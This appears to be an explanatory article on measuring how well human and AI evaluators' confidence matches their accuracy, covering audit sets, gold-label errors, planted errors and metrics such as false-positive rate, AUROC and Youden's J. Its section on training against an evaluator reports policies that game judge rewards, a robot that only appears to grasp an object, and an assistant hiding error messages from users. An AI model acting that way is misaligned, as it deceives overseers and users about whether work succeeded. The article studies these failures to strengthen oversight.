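# Measuring the gap between evaluators' confidence and their accuracy on AI outputs

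## Evaluators, confidence and accuracy

When an AI system answers a question, writes a program or attempts a proof, an evaluator has to decide whether the result is correct. The evaluator may be a person or another AI model. Evaluators make mistakes, and their confidence may not match how often they are right. An evaluator that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time is overconfident, and anyone who relies on it will trust some wrong outputs more than they should. The methods for measuring this are much older than language models. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, go back to early psychologists who asked people how sure they were of their answers. One of them, Henmon, had already concluded that confidence "is not a reliable index of accuracy".

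An evaluator can be completely confident in an incorrect output. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave college students with Python experience ten minutes to check each of several programs written by a language model. One student wrote four tests for a program, saw it pass all four, and was 100% confident that it was correct. The program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests that came with the problem.

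Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, counts this as one error. It would count the same one error if the student had chosen 75%. But the two ratings lead to different behaviour, because a program at 75% probably gets another look and a program at 100% gets used. The same blind spot appears when researchers rank model evaluators. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on 350 pairs of answers, each pair with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. R1-Distill-Qwen picked the right answer in 66% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 64%, so on accuracy there is little between them. The average distance between stated confidence and the share actually right was 27 points for R1-Distill-Qwen and 18 for Claude Sonnet 4. (Both are 2025 models, well behind the current ones.)

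### The four outcomes of a judgement

The policy is the model whose outputs the evaluator judges. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means whatever chooses the actions. An evaluator that is itself a model may be a general-purpose language model prompted to judge, a verifier trained for the job, or a reward model, which gives each output a single score.

Deciding whether a verdict is right or wrong requires a gold label, the best available record of whether the output is correct, from a source independent of the evaluator under test. The gold label for the student's program came from the benchmark's tests, which people had written without a time limit and which averaged about 34 per problem. Gold labels contain errors too. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) puts an unattainable "oracle" at the top of its scheme and treats both human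 annotators and the best models as approximations to it.

Sometimes the gold label is only available after evaluators have judged an output. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company at first thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, then changed its mind after reading the official commentary and outside analysis. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several submitted solutions that had looked credible.

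When outputs have gold labels, each judgement has four possible outcomes. Suppose an evaluator rates 400 outputs, half of them correct, on a four-level confidence scale and accepts any output it rates above 50%.

| Confidence that the output is correct | Verdict | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | accept | 80 | 20 |
| 70% | accept | 100 | 40 |
| 30% | reject | 20 | 40 |
| 10% | reject | 0 | 100 |
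| Total | | 200 | 200 |

The evaluator accepts 180 correct outputs (true positives) and 60 wrong ones (false positives). It rejects 140 wrong outputs (true negatives) and 20 correct ones (false negatives). So 320 of its 400 verdicts are right, an accuracy of 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. In some papers on error detection, a false positive is instead a correct output that the evaluator flags as wrong, so the definition needs checking in each paper.

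The base rate is the share of all judged outputs that are correct, which is 50% in this set. It matters because the person using the evaluator usually sees only the accepted outputs. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

In the table, 60 of the 240 accepted outputs are wrong, or 25%. If the same evaluator judges a harder batch, with only 100 correct outputs in 400, and accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rates as before, it accepts 90 of the 100 correct outputs and 90 of the 300 wrong ones. Its false-positive rate is still 30%, but half of the outputs it accepts are now wrong.

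### Two meanings of confidence

Papers use "confidence" to mean either the probability that the output is correct or the probability that the evaluator's verdict is right. An evaluator who gives an output a 10% chance of being correct is 90% confident in the verdict "wrong". If *p* is the probability that the output is correct, confidence in the verdict is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, treat confidence as the probability that the output is correct. Their participants read a model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right. In the paper's toy example, a reader gives 95% to a wrong answer to which the model had assigned only 46%. Fleming and Lau define confidence as the probability that one's own earlier judgement is correct. Tian and colleagues do much the same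 for models by taking the larger of two option probabilities. This suits their task, because picking the better of two answers leaves no single output to accept or reject. Both definitions can appear in one study. Wen and colleagues describe their ratings as confidence that the output is correct, but the students' screen offered the option "The code is wrong (75%)", which is a 25% rating on the paper's scale.

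An evaluator can look well calibrated on one measure but not on the other. In the example of 400 outputs, the evaluator was 90% sure of its verdict on 200 of them, the 100 it rated 90% likely to be correct and the 100 it rated 10% likely. It was right on 180 of those, or 90%. It was 70% sure of the other 200 verdicts and right on 140, or 70%. Its confidence in its verdicts therefore matched its accuracy. But only 80% of the outputs it rated 90% likely to be correct were correct, so it was overconfident when it accepted them. It was underconfident when it rejected the outputs it rated 10% likely, because all of those rejections were right. The two errors cancel out when accepted and rejected outputs are counted together.

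*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that an inexpensive model judge was right on 94.7% of the 3,744 items where its top label had a probability of 0.9 or more. This figure is useful for deciding which verdicts need a second opinion, but it does not show what share of wrong outputs the judge would confidently accept.

### Training against an evaluator

Evaluators also supply the signal that trains policies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a policy's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to score higher. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips. Other training methods replace the person with a program or a model. For mathematics or code, a program can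 often check the answer directly. For open-ended work, a model can mark an answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks, as in the experiments of Plesner and colleagues. Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) ties reward to confidence more directly. A judge model assesses whether a solution's final answer is correct, and the reward is a rescaled version of its probability for "Yes". A policy can therefore gain by being right more often or by making its errors harder to notice, and the reward alone doesn't show which has happened.

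In one of Wang's examples, the policy has to find how many pictures three children drew in total. It correctly works out 5, 8 and 28, but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge scores the solution at 0.82 and accepts it, so the wrong answer receives most of the reward available to a correct one.

An error can also be hidden from the evaluator. In the 2017 work, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a software version, in which an assistant installs a program for a user and can send error messages somewhere the user never looks. If the user takes a clean log as a sign of success, a hidden failure gets a better rating than a visible one. The paper proves that when evaluators see only part of what happened, standard RLHF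 can favour policies that look good over policies that do well. The result depends on the evaluator not knowing exactly how the policy behaves, since an ideal reasoner who knew this would discount the clean log.

AI assistants seem able to increase people's confidence in false answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants with a history of being helpful got participants to adopt a false answer in 96% of the relevant trials, and moved their confidence towards it by 49 percentage points. But an evaluator that agrees less with reference judges does not always train a worse model. Plesner and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with different judges and tested it on health questions. It scored 0.46 with Grok 4.20 as judge and 0.37 with GPT oss 20B, even though GPT oss 20B agreed better with the reference judges. Very weak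 judges could do real damage, but agreement did not reliably identify the best judge.

### Three faults that look alike

An evaluator with poor accuracy gets many verdicts wrong. For example, a student marking graduate-level proofs might get nearly four in ten wrong, but report confidence close to 50% on almost all of those. The student is not much use as a marker, but does not mislead anyone.

Poor discrimination means that confidence does not separate correct outputs from wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of rating every answer 60% when 60% of the answers are correct. The ratings match the frequency perfectly but don't help anyone decide which answers to use. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a random correct output gets a higher rating than a random wrong one, with ties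 counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Yona and colleagues simulated a model whose confidence in its own answers was well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones.

Overconfidence is confidence that is higher than accuracy. Fleming and Lau imagine a quiz player who is right 60% of the time, and who rates her right answers at 90% and her wrong ones at 80%. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is very overconfident. But her discrimination is perfect, and anyone who had seen enough of her past answers could read "90%" as right and "80%" as wrong. This wouldn't work for the evaluator who says 60% every time, because that confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

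A single judgement seldom shows whether an evaluator is overconfident. The student who was 100% confident in a broken program was plainly too sure, since 100% leaves no room for error. Had the student said 75%, the failure would have been very weak evidence of overconfidence, because a quarter of the programs that deserve a 75% rating are wrong. Distinguishing overconfidence from bad luck requires many judgements and gold labels to compare them with.

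## Audit sets with known answers

An audit set is a batch of outputs that already have gold labels. The auditor shows the outputs to an evaluator without the labels, records each verdict and the evaluator's confidence in it, and counts how often the verdict differs from the label. Most of the difficulty is in getting the labels right, because when a label is wrong, a correct verdict is counted as an error.

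### Building the set

The outputs in an audit set should come from the policy the evaluator will judge, because an evaluator that catches one policy's mistakes may miss another's. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic verifiers, recommends measuring a verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

Only wrong outputs can become false positives, so the audit's precision depends on how many wrong outputs it includes. With 200 of them, as in the example of 400 outputs, an auditor can estimate a false-positive rate of 30% to within about 6 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. With 20, the margin is about 20 points. A strong policy makes few errors, so the auditor may have to collect thousands of outputs or deliberately pick more of the wrong ones. The false-positive rate still applies to ordinary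 work if the auditor picks more wrong outputs, but the share of accepted outputs that are wrong does not, because the base rate has changed.

The next step is to assign the gold labels, ideally before the evaluator has given any verdict that could sway the labeller. This requires deciding what counts as correct. In the second batch of First Proof, the research-level mathematics challenge, two or three referees read the answers to each question and gave each answer one of four grades, from "essentially flawless" to rejected, as Harvard FAS reported. For the middle grades, they noted whether the problem was mathematical or a matter of missing citations. To convert these grades into right and wrong, an auditor must decide whether "publishable with major revisions" counts as right, and should do so before looking at the evaluator's verdicts.

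An evaluator who can tell which items are tests may check them more carefully than usual. So the audited items should look like ordinary work and arrive in the same queue, and a model evaluator should get the same prompt it gets in normal use. The share of wrong items also matters. If half the audited items are wrong but only one in twenty ordinary items is, a person may notice the increase and grow more suspicious, and the audit will then understate how many errors they normally miss.

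The auditor records the verdict and the stated confidence before giving any feedback. Feedback spoils an item for later use, because the evaluator may remember it. Publication can also spoil an item, since models train on public text. An auditor can check for this by comparing results on exposed and unexposed items. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI, which funded it, can see the solutions to most of the problems, and Epoch holds out the rest. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the exposed problems in the three easier tiers and 42% of the held-out ones. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the exposed problems and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. An auditor can likewise compare an evaluator's false-positive rates on old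 and new items, and retire the old ones if they have become easier.

### Planted errors

An auditor can create wrong outputs instead of waiting for them to occur. Airports have used this method for decades, under the name threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, a message reveals that the threat was artificial. Real bombs are too rare in ordinary work to measure screeners' accuracy, and every inserted image has a label known to be correct. The share of inserted threats that a screener lets through is a false-positive rate in the sense used here.

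Programmers check test suites in a similar way. In mutation testing, a tool creates altered versions of working code, each with one small change, such as "<" replaced with "≤", and the programmers count how many the tests catch. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* to pick small sets of effective tests out of very large ones.

Planted errors have two weaknesses. A change may be harmless, so that the "wrong" item is still right. Planted errors may also not resemble the errors a policy makes, especially a policy whose training has rewarded it for getting past an evaluator. Gupta and Joshi report that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers when those answers were synthetic corruptions of right ones. The rate could be much higher on wrong answers that a policy wrote itself. An auditor who plants errors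 in live work also has to remove them before anyone uses the work.

### Other sources of gold labels

An answer key is the easiest source of known answers. It works when each problem has one definite final answer, but a program still has to decide whether an output matches it. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrote a rope tension as *P*/(3√6) where the key had √6*P*/18. The two are equal, but the benchmark's automatic grader gave the model zero. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Checkers can also accept wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

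Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, avoided most of the matching problem. They collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and gave values for the physical quantities, including some irrelevant ones, so that nearly every answer was a number that was hard to guess. After the final runs, they still found two problems whose wording left a convention unspecified, and they widened the answer key to allow for this.

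For code, the usual source is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Their main weakness is that they miss some errors. Liu and colleagues give the example of a program ChatGPT wrote to return the sorted common elements of two lists. It sorts the elements but then converts them to a set, which doesn't preserve their order. The program still passed every test for that problem in HumanEval, a popular benchmark of 164 programming problems. When they raised the average number of tests per problem from about 10 to 764, models' measured success rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the expanded set.

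Added tests can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar extension of another benchmark, MBPP, where the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that the extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those samples were wrong. In another study they cite, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair a benchmark were defective.

Experts with no time limit can label outputs that have no answer key and no tests, such as proofs and explanations. But they can fall for the same plausible mistakes as the evaluators being measured. Having two people label the same item gives some idea of how often labels are wrong. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators read solutions written by a model and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers had 20% of the solutions labelled twice, then dropped annotators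 who agreed poorly with others and problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous, which removed about 20% of the data. Agreement is only indirect evidence that a label is correct, since two people can agree on a wrong one.

Audit sets built from formal proofs can still contain errors, though such proofs look like the safest source of known answers. Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepts one only if every step follows from the rules of logic, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. If somebody translated the problem incorrectly, a valid proof can settle the wrong question. An audit of five formal benchmarks in Gupta and Joshi's survey produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were empty and statements that nobody could prove.

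The label "incorrect" is weaker still, because a proof written in ordinary language can be sound even when its Lean version fails. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a collection of such proofs whose labels were derived from Lean, without human labelling. As a check, Claude Opus 5 read 100 of the proofs without seeing their labels. It found an error in 27 of the 47 labelled incorrect and none in the other 20. The model may have missed some errors, but it often had a good reason to disagree with the label. Where the recorded fault was in the formalization, it judged between 77% and 93% of the flagged steps to be sound. The 100 proofs were drawn before quality control cut the collection from 13,007 proofs to 10,634.

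A panel of stronger models is the usual last resort for open-ended work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses three frontier models this way and calls them a stronger reference but "not ground truth". Adding models to a panel helps less than the larger number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent votes.

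### How often published labels are wrong

Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on single steps of mathematical solutions. They cite Liu and colleagues for the HumanEval figure, which comes to about 18 of the 164 problems. Liu and colleagues test a program by comparing its results with those of the reference solution, so a flawed reference produces a wrong label only when some test input exposes the flaw. The share of wrong labels on judged programs therefore need not be 11%. The PRM800K figure comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which is mainly about training a mathematics model and is not an audit of PRM800K, so 20% should be treated as a rough estimate at most.

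Strong models have recently become good at exposing errors in answer keys. A typical problem in TheoPhysEval takes a world expert up to about a day, so it is easy to make a mistake in the solution. Chandra and colleagues at first counted several correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had set those problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the model. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

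Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts in many subjects, has needed several rounds of correction. A 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, cited by Ansari and colleagues, found that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Other researchers then released a corrected version, HLE-Verified. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) randomly sampled 200 questions that reviewers had approved or revised for that version, dropped 18 as unsuitable, and found that 15 of the remaining 182 official answers were still wrong. Correcting those 15 changed the marking of 11 of the strongest model's answers, all from wrong to right. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its legacy tests and uses a 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond, in its main index.

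The physics questions were worse. Ansari and colleagues had physicists review the 98 of 202 questions on which graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. The physicists attributed 8 of the failures to the model, 4 to the grader and 86 to the benchmark. Some of those 86 questions were too ambiguous to have a right answer, so the model was not necessarily correct on all of them. But anyone who tested an evaluator against the original labels would have learned very little about the evaluator.

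### What label errors do to a measured rate

Suppose a share *e* of the outputs labelled wrong are in fact right. Let *t* be the evaluator's true false-positive rate and *a* the share of right outputs that it accepts. Of the outputs labelled wrong, a share 1 − *e* really are wrong, and the evaluator accepts a fraction *t* of those. The remaining share *e* are right, and it accepts a fraction *a* of those. The auditor counts both groups as false positives, so:

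observed false-positive rate = (1 − *e*) × *t* + *e* × *a*

If *e* is 10%, the true false-positive rate *t* is 10%, and the evaluator accepts 90% of right outputs (*a*), real errors add 9 points to the measured false-positive rate and label errors add another 9. The measured rate is therefore 18%, nearly twice the true rate. A perfect evaluator, with *t* = 0 and *a* = 100%, would have a measured rate of 10%, all of it due to label errors.

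An auditor who knows *e* and *a* can recover the true rate by subtracting *e* × *a* from the observed rate and dividing by 1 − *e*. The result depends heavily on *e*. If *a* is 90%, an observed rate of 18% means a true rate of 14% when *e* is 5%, and of 5% when *e* is 15%. When *e* is 20%, label errors explain the whole 18% and the true rate is zero. These values of *e* are realistic, since in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong model answers that researchers collected proved to be right.

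The formula assumes that the evaluator is as likely to accept a mislabelled right output as any other right output. If the evaluator shares the labeller's mistakes, it will reject more of the mislabelled outputs and look better than it should.

Label errors distort the measured gap between confidence and accuracy in the same way. In the example of 400 outputs, the evaluator accepts 60 of the 200 wrong outputs and 180 of the 200 right ones. If 10% of the outputs in every cell of that table are mislabeled, 20 right outputs are labeled "wrong" and 20 wrong outputs are labeled "right". The observed false-positive rate then rises from 30% to 36%. Of the 100 outputs that the evaluator rated 90% likely to be correct, 80 are correct but only 74 are labeled "right", so the evaluator looks more overconfident than it is. Even an evaluator that was right 99% of the time when it reported 99% confidence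 would look overconfident, because its judgments would be more accurate than the labels.

### Rechecking the disagreements

The natural remedy is to recheck outputs where the evaluator confidently contradicts the label, because label errors are most common there. In the example, 26 of the outputs rated 90% are labelled wrong, and 8 of those labels (31%) are mistaken, three times the rate among all outputs labelled wrong. Experts who took no part in the original labelling should do the recheck. They should not know which answer came from the key and which verdict came from the evaluator, because they may otherwise defer to either.

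Rechecking only the disagreements creates its own bias because it leaves every error that the evaluator and the labels share. In the example, the evaluator and the labels disagree on 104 outputs. If the experts recheck all of these and make no mistakes, they correct 32 labels. But they don't recheck the 6 wrong outputs that were labeled right and that the evaluator accepted, or the 2 right outputs that were labeled wrong and that the evaluator rejected.

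| | With true labels | With flawed labels | After rechecking all disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 30% | 36% | 28% |
| Right outputs accepted | 90% | 84% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 74% | 82% |

The evaluator's measured accuracy was too low before the recheck and is too high after it. To correct for this, the experts can also recheck a random sample of the agreements. If they recheck a quarter of the 296 agreements, they should find about 2 label errors, each of which counts as 4 in the estimate for all the agreements. With so few errors the estimate is rough, but it isn't biased in the evaluator's favor.

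Published corrections often come from checking only the items where an answer disagreed with the key. *KisMATH* (2025) reports flaws in about 2% of 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers found these flaws by checking the problems where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the key. This method misses any problem where o3 made the same mistake as the key, so 2% is a minimum.

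The same problem affects the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 flawed questions and kept 116, but the physicists had reviewed only 12 of those. The other 104 stayed in because graders had accepted at least one of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts at them. The model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, and some of that rise must come from how the questions were selected. Ansari and colleagues respond that the model had often solved the removed questions correctly, so they were not simply the ones it failed. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show how many of the 104 are flawed.

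Reviewers checked every question in CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Reviewing every question gives better evidence than choosing which ones to review based on the model's answers.

The whole FrontierMath set was also reviewed. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

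## False-positive rates at each level of confidence

A false-positive rate depends on how confident an evaluator must be for its rating to count as acceptance. In a second invented example, another evaluator also rates 400 outputs, 200 correct and 200 wrong, but on a five-level scale that lets it answer 50% when it can't decide.

| Confidence that the output is correct | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs |
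|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84 | 36 |
| 70% | 56 | 24 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 30% | 24 | 56 |
| 10% | 6 | 54 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The evaluator accepts everything it rates above 50%, which is 140 correct outputs and 60 wrong ones, so its false-positive rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%. This rate helps someone choosing an evaluator predict how many of a policy's errors it will accept. If the policy makes 1,000 similar errors, the evaluator will accept about 300.

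The high-confidence false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs rated at or above a fixed high level. At 90% it is 36 out of 200, or 18%. It matters to people who act on confident verdicts without checking them. Suppose a team uses every output rated 90% and sends the rest to an expert. The expert may catch all 24 of the wrong outputs rated 70%, but never sees the 36 rated 90%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise points out that when judges abstain if unsure, their confident mistakes remain. The evaluator with the four-level scale also accepted 30% of wrong outputs, but it gave a 90% rating to only 20 of them. The team would let through 20 errors with that evaluator instead of 36, but couldn't learn this from the ordinary false-positive rate.

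An accepted output here has a 70% chance of being correct, since 140 of the 200 are correct. Accepting only the 120 outputs rated at 90% confidence wouldn't improve those odds, because 84 of them are correct, which is also 70%. A calibration curve would show this gap between 90% confidence and 70% accuracy.

As with the first evaluator, the share of accepted outputs that are correct depends on the base rate. It would be 95% if 90% of all outputs were correct, and only 21% if 10% were. Warnings have the same problem. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) estimates that if 1% of cases contained a fault, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would identify real ones, rising to 63% if 5% of cases did. (A "positive" in that setting is a flagged fault, the reverse of the usage here.)

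### How precise the rates are

With 200 wrong outputs, the 95% interval for the high-confidence false-positive rate is about 13% to 24%, calculated with the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions.

This interval assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent, which may not be true if the audit includes several answers to each problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based checkers in which failures on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, although problem difficulty may explain part of that. If the invented evaluator's errors were as strongly correlated, and its 200 wrong outputs were eight answers to each of 25 problems, those outputs would carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. The interval for the high-confidence rate would then run from about 9% to 32%.

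An auditor who sees no false positives can't conclude that the rate is zero. A rule of thumb called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at 3 divided by the number of chances for an error, so finding no false positives among 200 wrong outputs gives a limit of 1.5%. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the rule to a strict answer checker after an audit of 400 responses and gets 3/400, or 0.75%. But only wrong responses can become false positives, so the limit on the false-positive rate as defined here is higher unless all 400 were wrong.

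### Why accuracy hides accepted errors

The evaluator is right on 280 of its 400 verdicts, an accuracy of 70%. If it also accepted the outputs it rated 50%, it would accept 30 more correct outputs and 30 more wrong ones. Accuracy would still be 70%, but the false-positive rate would rise from 30% to 45%.

Accuracy is even less informative when most outputs are correct. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and about 7.5% of it was invalid. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a false-positive rate above 75%. A judge at exactly 96% and 25% would be about 91% accurate on this mix, which is lower than the 92.5% accuracy of a judge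 that approved everything.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its accuracy on the same mix works out to about 82%, so a ranking by accuracy would put it below judges that missed far more of the invalid feedback.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones can look better than they are for the same reason. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when judging GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

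### Fixing the cut-off in advance

The same ratings produce very different results depending on where acceptance starts.

| Accept at or above | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 73% | 57% | 62% |
| 50% | 85% | 45% | 65% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 42% | 18% | 70% | 62% |

An auditor who chooses the cut-off after seeing this table can report a false-positive rate of 73% or 18% for the same evaluator. A cut-off of 95% would give zero, because the evaluator's confidence never goes above 90%. The auditor should choose the cut-off based on how people will use the verdicts, and write it down before the audit starts. If a team plans to skip the expert check at 90% confidence, the auditor should test that level.

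When no confidence level is an obvious cut-off, the auditor has to choose one from data. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using labelled outputs separate from the audit set. Otherwise the cut-off will partly fit chance patterns in the audit set, and the evaluator will look better than it is.

### Caution and skill

An evaluator can lower its false-positive rate just by rejecting more outputs. Suppose the invented evaluator rejected a random half of the outputs it would have accepted. Its false-positive rate would drop from 30% to 15%, and its high-confidence rate from 18% to 9%. But it would accept only 35% of correct outputs instead of 70%, and the share of accepted outputs that were correct would stay at 70%.

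Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, describes an extreme case from a test of software that checks tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to other programs. One checker had a false-positive rate of zero on 80 wrong calls, but only because it failed to parse any of them. The test included no correct calls, which could have exposed the problem. AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model that accepted only 2.0% of synthetic wrong answers, is a less extreme case. It also rejected 39.2% of correct answers, according to Gupta and Joshi.

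A false-positive rate should be reported with sensitivity, the share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts. Specificity is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator rejects, or 100% minus the false-positive rate. Both are 70% for the invented evaluator. The coin raises specificity to 85% but cuts sensitivity to 35%.

Youden's *J* is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 0 for an evaluator that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, and 1 for a perfect one. The coin lowers the invented evaluator's *J* from 0.40 to 0.20, which shows that the evaluator lost skill even though its false-positive rate fell.

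Collot and colleagues argue for choosing judges by *J*, or by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and ranks judges identically. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses broke safety rules. Judge A missed 20 of these and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses, while judge B missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. B has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but A has the higher *J*, 0.61 to 0.49. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% when choosing by accuracy. However, they aimed to compare models, and *J* gives equal weight to both error rates. A team that can easily replace a rejected output but would suffer badly from accepting a wrong one might sensibly choose a judge with a lower *J*.

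*J* also changes with the cut-off, from 0.40 at 70% to 0.24 at 90% in the table. AUROC doesn't depend on a single cut-off because it uses every confidence level. Pairing each correct output with each wrong one makes 40,000 pairs. The correct output has the higher rating in 26,212 of them, and the two ratings tie in 6,936. Counting each tie as half gives 29,680 out of 40,000, which is an AUROC of 0.74.

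Suppose the evaluator becomes more cautious and lowers every rating by one step, so that 90% becomes 70%, 70% becomes 50%, and so on down to 10%, which becomes 5%. It now accepts only 18% of wrong outputs, and its high-confidence false-positive rate is zero. The evaluator is safer to rely on when it is confident, but its AUROC is still 0.74 because the order of the ratings hasn't changed, so it is no better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

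### Correcting a raw approval rate

Developers often report the share of a model's outputs that a judge approves as if it were the share that are correct. The approval rate includes wrong outputs that the judge accepted and leaves out correct ones that it rejected:

approval rate = share correct × sensitivity + (1 − share correct) × (1 − specificity)

If sensitivity and specificity are known, this can be solved for the share correct:

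share correct = (approval rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the evaluator approves 200 of 400 outputs, or 50%. The formula gives (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%, which is the true share of correct outputs. The raw approval rate is also right, but only because the evaluator accepted 60 wrong outputs and rejected 60 correct ones. If the same evaluator approves 62% of another policy's outputs, the formula estimates that 80% are correct. A policy with 20% correct outputs would get 38% approval. The gap between these two policies is 60 points in accuracy but only 24 in approval. Collot and colleagues explain that a judge multiplies every real difference by *J*, which is 0.4 here.

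Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build estimates and confidence intervals for LLM judges on this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. The paper appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Its intervals allow for errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity as well as in the approval rate. Before some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected estimate is:

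[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Here *p* is the approval rate among *n* new outputs and *θ* is the corrected share correct. The judge's specificity *q*₀ is estimated from *m*₀ outputs labelled wrong, and its sensitivity *q*₁ from *m*₁ outputs labelled correct. Dividing by *J*² makes the interval much wider when the judge is weak. If the invented evaluator approves 620 of 1,000 new outputs, the method gives an interval of about 65% to 96% around the estimate of 80%. Even an unlimited number of verdicts on new outputs would only reduce the margin from 15 points to 13, because the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity would remain.

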